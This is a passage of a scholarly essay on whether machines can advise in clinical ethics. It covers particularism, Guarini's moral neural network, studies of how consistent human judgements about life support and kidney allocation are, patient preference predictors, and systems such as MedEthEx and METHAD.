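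Richardson replies that a specification has to fit with everything else the person accepts. If the daughter discounts vague remarks here, she must also discount them when they favour treatment. This makes convenient exceptions harder to justify, though two people could still arrive at different but coherent sets of specified principles. In a machine, specified principles would have the same gaps as any other handwritten rules.

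### Reasoning from settled cases

Casuistry starts from cases instead of principles. Albert Jonsen, who revived it with Stephen Toulmin in the 1980s, had served on an American commission on research ethics whose members often agreed about a case while disagreeing about why. A casuist looks for cases with a settled answer and asks which of them the new one most resembles. For example, doctors respect a refusal of dialysis from a patient with full capacity, and they treat an unconscious stranger in an emergency when nobody knows his wishes. The woman with dementia falls somewhere between these cases, so a casuist would ask whether her remark makes her case similar enough to the first to be decided the same way.

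But any two cases are alike in countless ways, so critics of casuistry say the real decision is which cases to compare. Someone who already wants dialysis for her will compare her to the stranger.

Casuists can reply that some comparisons are plainly better than others. The philosopher Guarini illustrates this with people trapped in a cave by a large man stuck in the only exit. In one version they can get out only by killing him, in another they have to wound him gravely, and in the third they just ask him to push harder. Someone who thinks the killing is permissible might reasonably argue by analogy with the wounding, but it would be perverse to argue from the request. Guarini argues that killing and wounding both count against the act, even where saving everyone outweighs them, while nothing counts against asking. If so, judgements of similarity depend on how the features of each case count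 for or against the act, and people can debate those features openly. Casuistry still has no way to guard against a settled case that everyone has judged wrongly.

### Reading a decision as part of a life

Narrative ethicists treat a medical decision as an episode in the patient's life and ask which choice makes sense given what came before. They point out that a medical record is already a story, told by the doctor. A record that reads "81-year-old female, moderate dementia, end-stage kidney disease" leaves out nearly everything that would explain why she might dislike machines.

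The same events in a patient's life can fit more than one story. A daughter may describe her mother as a fighter who never gave up, while a neighbour remembers a private woman who hated being handled. A choice can also fit a patient's life story and still be bad, as when someone who has always neglected herself refuses a simple antibiotic.

The best reply is that the consultant should collect several versions of the story, note who tells each one and what they leave out, and use the result to inform a judgement. Narrative ethics is then mainly a way to find facts that emerge in conversation, and the consultant needs other methods to reach a decision. A program with a fixed input form has no place for this material, although a language model can at least take in the whole story.

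### Doing without principles

Moral particularism is the strongest version of this view. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. His central claim, the holism of reasons, is that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. If you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. The fact that an act is considerate is usually a reason to do it, but it is no reason to wipe a torturer's brow.

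This conflicts even with Ross's *prima facie* principles, since he thought a promise always gives some reason to keep it. Dancy asks what happens if I promise not to keep my next three promises.

Defenders of principles can build the exceptions into the reason, so that it becomes "I promised, it was not immoral, and nobody forced me". Dancy replies that the additions are enabling conditions. The absence of force, for example, must hold for the promise to be a reason, but it is not itself a reason to keep the promise. Similarly, if the woman would welcome more time, that may allow a longer life to count in favour of dialysis without being a separate reason for it.

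Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. At the deepest level some reasons seem constant, such as the fact that an act makes an animal suffer. Dancy can accept a few constant reasons, because he claims only that moral thought doesn't depend on them. A designer can largely ignore this dispute, because the facts in a hospital record, such as a survival estimate or a diagnosis, are not ultimate reasons, and both philosophers can agree that their weight varies.

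Dancy finds the objection about learning the hardest to answer. If a fact that mattered in one case need not matter in the next, it is unclear what experience could teach anyone. He compares moral experience to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and in "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers know a range of uses and can follow new ones without a formula. An experienced doctor likewise knows the various ways a patient's age can matter, and checks whether it matters this time. The comparison describes this skill but does not explain how anyone acquires it.

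### Learning what nobody can write down

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a position on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If that is correct, programmers could never finish writing the rules, and a machine would have to learn from examples.

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without moral rules. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Guarini built a small one to examine the idea. It receives a case one phrase at a time and classifies it as permissible or impermissible. In each case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and eight possible consequences.

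Guarini trained the network on 59 labelled cases and tested it on 267 others. The training set included four cases of killing someone to escape an imposed burden, labelled impermissible, and four of allowing someone to die for the same reason, labelled permissible. The test set had 33 more of each, and the network classified all 66 consistently with the training labels. Guarini gave it no rule about burdens and did not tell it which cases were alike. The network learned much better when Guarini supplied a label after each part of a case, and some versions could not learn at all from a single label at the end.

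Guarini then examined how the trained network represented the cases internally. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people pushed a case towards one side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering pushed it towards the other. The network classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible, yet the example he examined lay closer to the permissible cases by one statistical measure of distance. He thinks that killing counted against the act throughout and escape from the burden counted for it, but that their relative weights changed between the network's internal layer and its output.

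Guarini argues against the strongest forms of holism, which hold that features have no tendency to count one way or the other outside a particular case. If that were true, a learner would have to store a separate verdict for every combination of features and could not classify a new one. Dancy's moderate holism avoids this problem because it gives features a default direction that context can reverse. Guarini prefers standards that fix the direction in which a feature counts and let its weight vary, with a list of exceptions short enough for people to use when they reason.

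The experiment makes it plausible that a machine can learn moral distinctions nobody has written down as rules. But Guarini chose the 14 motives and consequences in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a network could identify what was relevant, request a missing fact or talk to anyone. On his interpretation, killing always counted in the same direction, so the network did not have to learn a reversal like the one in the dialysis score. Networks of this general type can represent products such as LW, but the obstacle in medicine is finding enough labelled cases to learn them from.

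### Context that may not be information

The context discussed so far could in principle be given to a machine as data. Some philosophers think that part of context depends on who is reasoning with whom. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With aggressive treatment, the father will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Without it, the father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

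Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning. There would be nothing wrong with Adam using an app to calculate a mortgage, since anyone could do that for him, but the decision about his father is his own, and any remorse will be about what he did. Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life. Someone who has faced the same choice about a parent may have something to tell Adam, even if the same words from another person would not help him. A machine has no such life behind its words and no face or voice to show that it means them, so it can advise him only as a book can, at most.

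The example is persuasive partly because Adam stops thinking. He would be just as shallow if he telephoned a professor of ethics and obeyed. The argument is therefore strongest against handing over the decision, and it does not rule out a program that asks Adam what his father cared about. Sparrow accepts that facts and theoretical ideas are equally useful whoever supplies them. His claim that ethical expertise does not exist is also a problem for human consultants, who are usually strangers to the family. They can still notice whose wishes the daughter is describing, even if they have never lost a parent.

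*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* makes the narrower argument that patients should help interpret a program's output as well as report their preferences. The paper calls them "fellow workers", a phrase O'Neill takes from Kant. Doctors often follow a program's recommendation against their own better judgement, and warning them about this has had little success. If a patient asks why the doctor trusts the recommendation, the doctor has to find an independent reason for it. The patient's account can also be evidence against the output. For example, some American programs predict who will misuse opioids, and a doctor who believes the prediction over the patient may refuse pain relief to someone who needs it.

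The paper proposes this arrangement but doesn't test it, and many patients in ethics consultations cannot reason along with their doctors. For such patients, it says the form of co-reasoning should vary with the patient group. That gives staff little guidance with a woman who has moderate dementia, though she may still show them something important by relaxing during a session or resisting the needle.

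In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Mussie (2026) applies a relational argument to African health systems. A program in a rural clinic gives an elderly widow low priority for referral to a distant hospital because her medical risk is moderate. The clinician knows that her only caregiver is available for a short time, that the journey requires a financial sacrifice from her family, and that she may never get there if she doesn't go now. Mussie thinks the recommendation is ethically incomplete even if the risk score is accurate.

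This is a good example of missing facts, but a weaker example of context that no machine could use, because a form could ask about caregivers and travel. Mussie's argument about authority is harder to answer with a longer form. A clinic may depend on a program that a foreign company built and trained on patients elsewhere, and may be unable to check or change it. The local clinician is still formally in charge and takes the blame when things go wrong, but the company has largely decided what counts as good reasoning.

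Mussie also draws on Ubuntu, a family of African moral theories in which people become persons through their relationships with others. In Mussie and colleagues' interviews in Ethiopia about the care of older people, the family's views sometimes outweighed the patient's preferences and the clinician's advice. A program designed for one patient choosing alone would misrepresent those decisions. But Mussie warns against romanticising the community, since relatives can also pressure or silence a patient. Giving the daughter a larger role might reflect how her family makes decisions or suppress her mother's wishes.

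### A test for each problem

A hospital could test for each problem before using an advisory system. To test for missing facts, investigators can describe the dialysis case without the remark about machines and check whether the system asks what the patient wanted before it recommends anything. A system with a fixed list of inputs, such as METHAD, can ask only for what is on the list. Investigators should also count pointless questions, because otherwise a system that asked about everything would pass.

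To test whether the weight of one fact depends on another, evaluators can change a decisive fact and keep the rest of the case the same. Clinicians would first have to agree that the fact is decisive. In one version, a woman tells her nurses that she looks forward to every week, and in the other she tells them that each week is a burden. The recommendation should change, as it should in the altered-vignette experiments researchers have run on language models.

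Testing whether a system can pick out relevant facts requires a full medical record. Investigators can leave the nurse's note about the drip among several hundred pages, then compare the system's recommendation with the one it gives when it receives only a single page that includes the note. If the system mentions the danger of bleeding only in the short version, it can use the fact but can't find it in a full record.

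The last test is whether the patient, or someone speaking for her, can correct the system. Suppose the daughter remembers that her mother made the remark after visiting a brother on a ventilator and never objected to ordinary hospital treatment. The system should reconsider its interpretation of the remark and show how this affects its advice. Mussie also wants hospitals to check how often clinicians override a system and whether patients feel heard. But a system that gives way to everyone is useless, so if the daughter insists more loudly on dialysis without offering new information, the recommendation should stay the same.

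## How consistent and accurate human judgement is

Judging whether a machine would be more objective than people requires knowing how well people do. Most decisions in clinical ethics have no established correct answer to check against, so researchers measure how often people agree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Predicting what a patient would have wanted is a partial exception, because researchers can ask patients who still have capacity and compare their answers with other people's guesses.

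### Different people, same case

Cook, Guyatt and colleagues (1995), in *Determinants in Canadian health care workers of the decision to withdraw life support*, surveyed 1,361 intensive-care staff (149 senior doctors, 142 junior doctors and 1,070 nurses) at 37 university-affiliated hospitals. Each respondent read two of 12 short written cases and chose one of five levels of care for each, from comfort measures to full intensive care. A majority agreed on a level in only one of the 12 cases. In eight cases, more than 10% chose opposite extremes.

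The lack of a majority can reflect small differences in judgement, since two nurses who pick neighbouring levels out of five mostly agree. The choices at opposite extremes show more serious disagreement, because some staff would have tried every treatment for a patient whom others would only have kept comfortable.

The same staff largely agreed about which factors matter. Out of 17, they gave most importance to the patient's chances of surviving the current episode and of surviving in the long term, mental function before the illness, and age. But they disagreed about which decision these factors supported for a particular patient. Their choices also varied with the city they worked in, the years since they graduated and the number of beds in their unit. Experience might improve a doctor's judgement, but the patients were hypothetical, so it is hard to see why the size of the doctor's own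 unit should affect the choice.

*Confidence in life-support decisions in the intensive care unit* (1998) analyses 1,306 completed questionnaires from the same survey. Respondents felt very confident about 34% of their decisions, and senior doctors were very confident more often (40%) than nurses (29%) or junior doctors (23%). Answers still varied considerably when the analysis included only the most confident ones, so guessing does not fully explain the disagreement. A senior doctor's certainty is therefore weak evidence that a colleague would decide the same way.

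Ethics specialists also disagreed. In the early 1990s, attendees at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation answered a questionnaire about a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who is awake at times but shows no awareness. The sample was 154 people, with a response rate of 77%, and 62% of respondents were ethics consultants. The questionnaire's seven vignettes differed in what the patient had requested in an advance directive and what the family wanted. In the vignette where both wanted life-prolonging treatment stopped, 93% of respondents recommended stopping all of it. Recommendations varied considerably in the other six. No respondent followed the advance directive in every vignette, and respondents' recommendations were related to the treatment they would want for themselves in that condition.

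That last finding is troubling, because a consultant's own wishes about life in a vegetative state should have no bearing on someone else's treatment. Doctors show a similar pattern. Christakis and Asch (1995), in *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support*, gave doctors four vignettes in which withdrawing life support agreed with both the patient's earlier goals and the family's current wishes. The doctors' willingness to withdraw it still varied with their personal characteristics, and Catholic and Jewish doctors were less willing than others. Doctors who were more willing in the vignettes also reported withdrawing life support more often in practice, so their answers seem to partly reflect how they work.

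Newer evidence about ethics consultants is more limited. Kelly Turner and colleagues asked 95 consultants and educators which references they relied on, and Stacey Kusterbeck reports that they named 451 different ones. Consultants can reach the same advice from different books, but any consistency among them doesn't come from a shared literature. *Clinical Ethics Consultation: Examining how American and Japanese experts analyze an Alzheimer's case* compares two consultants from each country. All four tried to build consensus, but they assessed the surrogate differently and made different recommendations. Four people cannot represent two countries, but the result shows that consultants who share a method can still give different advice.

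### Variation on real wards

*Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide* (2021), or the Ethicus-2 study, reports what staff did in 199 units in 36 countries, whereas vignettes show what people say they would do. During a six-month period in 2015 and 2016, 12,850 of the 87,951 patients admitted either died or had some limit placed on life-sustaining treatment. Staff can limit a treatment by withholding it (not starting or increasing it) or withdrawing it (stopping it once it is under way). The table gives two outcomes as a share of each region's study patients.

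| Region | Staff withdrew treatment | Patient died after failed resuscitation |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 52.8% | 3.7% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 45.7% | 4.3% |
| Latin America | 5.8% | 28.0% |
| Africa | 13.0% | 65.4% |

These large differences do not measure inconsistency in judgement, because the patients had different illnesses and the study found that age, diagnosis and national legislation were all associated with limits on treatment. A doctor in Latin America and one in northern Europe might make the same decision for the same patient under the same law. The African figures also come from only 162 patients.

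Sprung, Ricou and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in End-of-Life Practices in European Intensive Care Units*, followed the same 22 units over time, which removes some of these differences. Among patients who died or had treatment limited, staff limited treatment for 68.3% in 1999–2000 and 89.7% in 2015–2016. The gap between northern and central European units in how often they withdrew treatment narrowed from 8.4 percentage points to 1.2, but southern European units still withdrew it much less often.

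Sprung and colleagues suggest several causes, including new laws and guidelines, better palliative care and more knowledge of patients' long-term prospects. The later patients were also a little older. The figures show that expert practice changes over time, but not whether this change was an improvement. An algorithm trained on these units' decisions in 2000 would have agreed well with experts at the time but poorly with the same units 16 years later.

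Clinicians at the same institution can also disagree. *Ethical challenges and moral conflicts in periviability prenatal counseling* reviews research on clinicians who advise parents when a baby may be born so early that survival is doubtful. Some clinicians gave priority to the prognosis, while others at the same institution put the mother, the baby's suffering or the relationship with the family first, so parents could hear conflicting messages. The review suggests that such counselling may lack standard goals partly because families differ in what they need from it, and it doesn't treat all of this variation as a fault.

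### Whether people agree with themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about the same cases more than once, which none of the studies above did. The cases concerned kidney allocation, the decision that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an algorithm to help with. Members of the public compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

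They measured stability separately for each person and each repeated pair:

stability = answers matching the person's more frequent choice ÷ all the person's answers to that pair

Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten would score 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would average about 59%, because the score is based on whichever side came up more often.

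The larger of two experiments had 52 participants who answered enough questions for analysis. Average stability was above 99% on three easy pairs, about which nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. A person who is 86% stable will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24), compared with half the time for someone choosing at random. At that rate, a patient could still miss a kidney because of the day the question was asked.

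Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to alter it in fewer than 2% of trials. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. Answers were less stable when a participant's estimated weights put the two patients close together, and the size of the gap correlated with stability at 0.43.

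This suggests that a participant may choose one patient today and the other tomorrow because she considers them equally deserving, not because she has changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues accept this possibility but add that the result still matters to the patients. A hospital that knew of the tie could hold a lottery, which would at least be fair and open, whereas an unstable judge chooses effectively at random without anyone being able to see it.

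Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This small difference probably exaggerates people's inconsistency, because the models of the same person were each fitted to only one session, while the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions. When the researchers ran the single-session analysis on answers simulated with a fixed rule, agreement was still only 88.6%.

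Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. These 404 changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models from different sessions also agreed slightly less the more days separated the sessions.

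Some participants started with a fairly simple way of deciding and relied more heavily on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that an algorithm should ignore the change if tiredness caused it and should learn the later answers if reflection did. Because the record of choices looks the same in both cases, they conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

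Unstable participants were also harder to predict. Individually trained neural networks had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for those who were stable in both respects. All of these participants were lay people deciding about imaginary patients, with nothing at stake. Transplant surgeons may be more stable because they have had practice, or less stable because they are tired at night, and neither experiment can show which.

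### Telling noise from reasonable disagreement

Judgements vary for several reasons, and only some of them are faults. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, such as when a recommendation depends on who is on duty or the time of day. Under value pluralism, two consultants may weigh comfort against longer life differently without either necessarily being mistaken. Consultants may also rightly give different advice because their patients are different.

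Repeating the question is the simplest way to start separating settled disagreement from uncertainty or inattention. Suppose that at one hospital six out of ten consultants always recommend dialysis for the 81-year-old woman and four never do. At another hospital, each of the ten consultants recommends it 60% of the time. A single survey would find a 60–40 split at both hospitals. A second survey of the same people would show that the consultants at the first hospital hold settled, opposing views, while those at the second are unsure or inattentive.

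The arithmetic is straightforward if a recommendation of dialysis counts as 1 and a recommendation against it as 0. When a share p of all answers is 1, their variance is p(1 − p), and it divides into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages

The total variance in both hospitals is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the hospital with settled views, all of it comes from differences between people, while in the other hospital all of it comes from variation in each person's own judgements.

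The kidney data allow a rough version of this calculation. On one controversial pair, participants chose patient A in 52.9% of answers, which gives a total variance of about 0.25. Average stability on that pair was 86.4%, so the variance within people was at most about 0.12. At least half of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between people in which patient they preferred. Averaging all the answers would have removed the wavering, but it would also have turned a lasting, almost even split into a result in favour of patient A.

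Differences between people can last without being reasonable. The consultants who always recommend dialysis might overestimate how long it would extend this woman's life, a mistake that better information could correct. They might also be influenced by something they would reject as a reason if they noticed it, such as the number of beds in their unit. A pluralist can defend only the differences that remain once people have the same facts and still stand by their reasons. Even then, pluralism mainly protects the patient's ranking of values. In Christakis and Asch's vignettes, the patient's goals were known and the family agreed with them, so the doctor's own ranking should have counted for little.

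Context is harder to deal with because the two main kinds of study have opposite weaknesses. Any particular difference in Ethicus-2 might have had a good explanation at the bedside that the researchers never recorded. A vignette removes most such explanations by giving everyone the same few lines of text, but respondents can't examine the patient, question the family or wait a day to see whether the patient improves. Vignettes are therefore useful for detecting noise and bias, but they don't give a good estimate of how much unjustified variation there is on a real ward.

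Respondents may also fill in missing context. One doctor reads "daughter wants everything done" and pictures a devoted carer, while another remembers a relative who had not visited for years. They are then answering slightly different cases, and some of their disagreement might disappear if they could ask about the daughter. Doctors on real wards can ask, but they also face fatigue, hurried handovers and pressure from relatives, so they are not necessarily more consistent there.

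The factors people name can change with the setting too. Age was one of the four most important factors in the Canadian survey. But when intensive-care specialists at one Canadian academic unit rated the reasons for their actual decisions over a year, age was one of the two least important. They may have had better information about each patient's prospects, which would make age less useful as a clue, or they may have preferred not to admit how much it mattered.

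A better design would compare reasons as well as verdicts. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, describe an exercise in England in which several research ethics committees review the same project. They compare the minutes and calculate what share of all the themes raised belongs to a set of top themes. These committees approve research and don't advise on patients, but hospitals could use the same method. Two consultants might both recommend a trial of dialysis, one because the patient's daughter insists and the other because a remark the patient once made is ambiguous. Because their reasons differ, they may well disagree in a later case where the daughter says nothing.

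### Predicting what the patient would want

*Examining choice to cease mechanical ventilation* (2004) describes research by the Canadian Critical Care Trials Group on why doctors take critically ill patients off ventilators. The group found that the strongest determinants were often the doctor's beliefs that the patient would not want life support or was unlikely to survive, and that these often mattered more than age or severity of illness. This is reassuring if doctors perceive patients' wishes accurately.

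To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers describe a situation to a person who has capacity and ask which treatments she would accept. They separately ask her likely surrogate to predict her answers, then count the matches. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler as finding that surrogates' accuracy in such vignette studies is below 70%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score 50%. The 81-year-old's daughter may know something useful about her mother's wishes, but a doctor who treats the daughter's prediction as her mother's own decision will often be wrong.

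The patient's own answer is an imperfect standard for judging predictions, because she gives it while healthy enough to answer. She may want something else once she is ill, or once she has dementia and no longer minds what she used to dread. If her answers also vary, that limits how accurate any predictor can be. For someone who accepts dialysis on 86 occasions out of 100 and refuses it on the other 14, no predictor can do better than 86% except by luck. Benzinger and colleagues' review cites a critic who argues that the "unpredictable instability of preferences" limits every model. The limit applies to surrogates too. The kidney experiments concerned other people's treatment, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for choices about one's own.

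About a decade before Starke and Jox wrote, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions and record facts about each respondent. For a patient who lacks capacity, the algorithm would then use her characteristics and circumstances to estimate what she would probably choose. In the invented case, it might calculate that most women of her age with moderate dementia and failing kidneys would refuse dialysis. It could not take the remark about machines into account unless the survey had included something like it.

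In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, called P4, to include such evidence. Developers would further train a large language model on text written by or about the patient, such as emails, notes, records of earlier decisions or a questionnaire she completed in advance. Earp and colleagues argue that this could produce a kind of "digital psychological twin" and respect her autonomy better than existing methods. One of them, Sinnott-Armstrong, discloses in the paper by Keswani and colleagues that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

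Starke and Jox observed in June 2024 that nobody had yet tested a preference predictor of either kind. A fair test would have to compare predictors with surrogates on overall accuracy and also on accuracy for patients with unusual wishes, who have the most to lose from a prediction based on other people. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients would refuse dialysis in a certain condition and 20 would accept it. A program that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time and beats surrogates who are right 70% of the time. But it is wrong for all 20 patients who would accept dialysis, whereas surrogates who are equally accurate for both groups would be right for 14 of them.

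Starke and Jox also worry that a personalised language model, fine-tuned on a patient's own words, might repeat the views most common in its original training data using her favourite phrases. It would then sound like her without reflecting what she wanted. They cite evidence that language models of the time gave contradictory answers when a question was reworded, and that further training did not fix this. Newer models may do better, but they could still imitate a patient convincingly while misrepresenting her wishes. Her daughter may find a prediction harder to doubt when it uses her mother's turns of phrase than when it is given as a percentage.

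### Whether an accurate prediction respects the patient

Starke and Jox would still object to a predictor that had overcome all these technical problems and was right about almost everyone, because they think respect for autonomy involves more than getting the answer right. A coin toss could match a patient's preference by accident. Respecting her means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences and applying it, which usually requires knowing her and her story for a long time. They add that only another autonomous being can fully do this, since persons give this kind of respect to one another.

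The point about reasons is the more persuasive part of the objection. If the woman disliked machines because her brother died on a ventilator, a good surrogate can ask whether dialysis resembles what happened to him. A predictor based only on a correlation between age and refusing dialysis provides no explanation of why its answer should apply to her. A surrogate who knows the reason can also adapt to something unforeseen, such as a gentler form of dialysis at home.

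But a coin toss is a poor comparison for a predictor that is reliably right because it draws on what the patient herself wrote. Surrogates also often fail the proposed standard. Many authors reviewed by Benzinger and colleagues favour predictors because surrogates frequently choose treatment the patient would not have wanted. A son who loves his mother, understands her reasons and still gets her wishes wrong may subject her to months of treatment she would have refused. Respecting her autonomy surely includes some concern about that outcome.

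A more modest reply lets a person decide and treats the prediction as evidence. If the daughter found an old letter in which her mother described her fear of hospitals, nobody would object that the letter was not an autonomous being. The daughter would show respect by reading it and thinking about what it meant. She could treat a prediction the same way, provided she could learn what it was based on and how often such predictions are wrong. The mother might also have agreed to this use of her emails while she had capacity, much as people now choose a surrogate.

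Starke and Jox anticipate this reply and doubt it would work in practice. They argue that once a predictor had proved more accurate than surrogates, no surrogate would feel able to contradict it, so the program would in effect decide. Surrogates and clinicians might welcome this, because the choice is distressing and letting a machine make it is easier. Other authors cited in Benzinger and colleagues' review count the same relief as a benefit. Both views could be right about different families. A prediction might help a daughter who already suspects her mother would refuse but can't bear to say so, and it might give another daughter an excuse not to think about her mother.

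Starke and Jox would rather put effort into advance care planning, in which people discuss their values and wishes with relatives and clinicians while they still can. They cite evidence that it makes surrogates more accurate. It also avoids the objection about persons, because the conversation takes place between people. If someone had asked the 81-year-old years ago what she meant by machines, her daughter and her doctor would have far less to guess. Planning comes too late for patients who lost capacity before anyone asked, but what they left behind might still be useful to a predictor.

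## Advisory systems built for clinical ethics

### A rule learned from four refusals

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma, in which an adult with decisional capacity has refused a treatment that a clinician recommended. The clinician can only accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe how they built the program.

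Anderson and colleagues' first attempt at machine ethics was a program called Jeremy, which applied Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person affected, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this was. Jeremy multiplied each estimate by its likelihood and recommended the action with the highest total. A machine can do this arithmetic more strictly and impartially than a person. But most ethicists reject the theory, which can favour killing one person to save five, so the team turned to *prima facie* principles. When those conflict, people must rely on intuition, and the team worried that anyone could then rationalise what they already wanted to do. They hoped a program could learn a rule for such conflicts from cases on which ethicists agree.

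In the dilemma MedEthEx addresses, a clinician can accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on three of the four principles. Scores for non-maleficence and beneficence run from −2 to +2. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is reasonably free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 18 versions, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them.

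| Refused treatment | Harm from refusing | Lost quality of life | Fully autonomous | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection, refused for long-standing religious reasons | severe | large | yes | accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus, refused because of a false rumour | none | some | no | accept |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, refused by a man who wrongly thinks he is free of cancer | some | some | no | try again |
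| Simple surgery for a large facial growth, refused by a patient who seems depressed | none | large | no | try again |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from positive and negative examples. The right answers in the table were the positive examples, and swapping the two actions produced the negative ones. The algorithm takes a positive example and looks for loose conditions that cover it but no negative example. It repeats this until the conditions it has found cover every positive example.

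In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores +1 on non-maleficence and accepting scores −1, so trying again is ahead by 2 on that duty and behind by 2 on autonomy. From this case the algorithm derived the condition that trying again is right if it is ahead by at least 1 on non-maleficence and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy. Trying again can never meet this condition when the refusal is fully autonomous, because it is then behind by 3 on autonomy.

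Under the combined learned conditions, a clinician should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and the patient faces either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise, the clinician should accept it. The clinician would therefore accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 versions and challenge it in seven. According to Anderson and colleagues, the rule also covered the 14 versions outside the training set. They took the correct answers from the work of two bioethicists and from the views of the ethicist on their team.

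The rule allows one fact to change the importance of another. Harm is a reason to press a patient who has a false belief about his cancer, but no amount of harm justifies pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues chose a logical method partly because they thought a fixed weight for each principle could not express such relationships. The rule is also consistent, and anyone can read it and object to it.

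However, the user still has to judge whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the clinician's original concern. The team's design includes questions about each principle and requests for more information, which would help if the missing facts concern those principles. It would not help with the 81-year-old, whose dementia puts her outside the one dilemma that MedEthEx covers.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the approach to other fields with GenEth, a program that works through dilemmas with ethicists and turns their answers into principles for a particular domain. They tested it with an "Ethical Turing Test", which counts how often ethicists choose the same action as the program. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions and agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. But 60% of the questions came from cases the program had trained on,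 and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project, so the figure probably overstates how often outside ethicists would agree with GenEth about new cases.

### Twenty questions about a patient

METHAD, which Meier and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich, covers a much wider range of dilemmas, from abortion to consent in children. It recommends for or against starting or continuing a treatment. They based it on the four principles because the same factors recur in many types of case and a designer can turn them into numbers. They settled on 20 questions, aiming to capture the peculiarities of a case without asking so many that busy staff would give up.

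For the 81-year-old, the user would first answer questions about her present health and her likely future without dialysis. The user would then estimate how far dialysis could lengthen her life or improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. Similar questions cover harm, and another asks how willing she is to take risks. A slider records whether she would prefer a longer life or a better one. Meier and colleagues mention dialysis as a treatment that can lengthen life at the expense of its quality.

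METHAD has four levels of decisional capacity, from "not capable" to "fully capable". When capacity is impaired, the user rates how well any written instructions fit the decision and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. The form draws attention to some missing facts that a hurried doctor might overlook, but it cannot show what the woman meant by "machines".

The form does not cover wealth or religion, and METHAD treats identical answers the same way, so it is impartial in that limited sense. But the answers themselves can be biased. Meier and colleagues point out that people who have never had a disability often underestimate disabled people's quality of life. A doctor who rated a disabled patient's quality of life too low could get advice against treatment, and the output would not reveal the mistake. Staff can fill in the form with the patient, which should help when the patient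 is able to take part.

Justice is the one principle METHAD leaves out. Philosophers disagree about how to distribute healthcare fairly, and so do countries. Britain's health service puts great weight on getting the most health from its budget, while American healthcare has traditionally emphasised individual freedom. Meier and colleagues did not want to build one country's politics into the program, so the user has to judge whether a treatment costs too much. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reply that social and economic conditions are closely connected to the other factors in an ethical decision, and they consider any such algorithm unethical if it leaves out justice.

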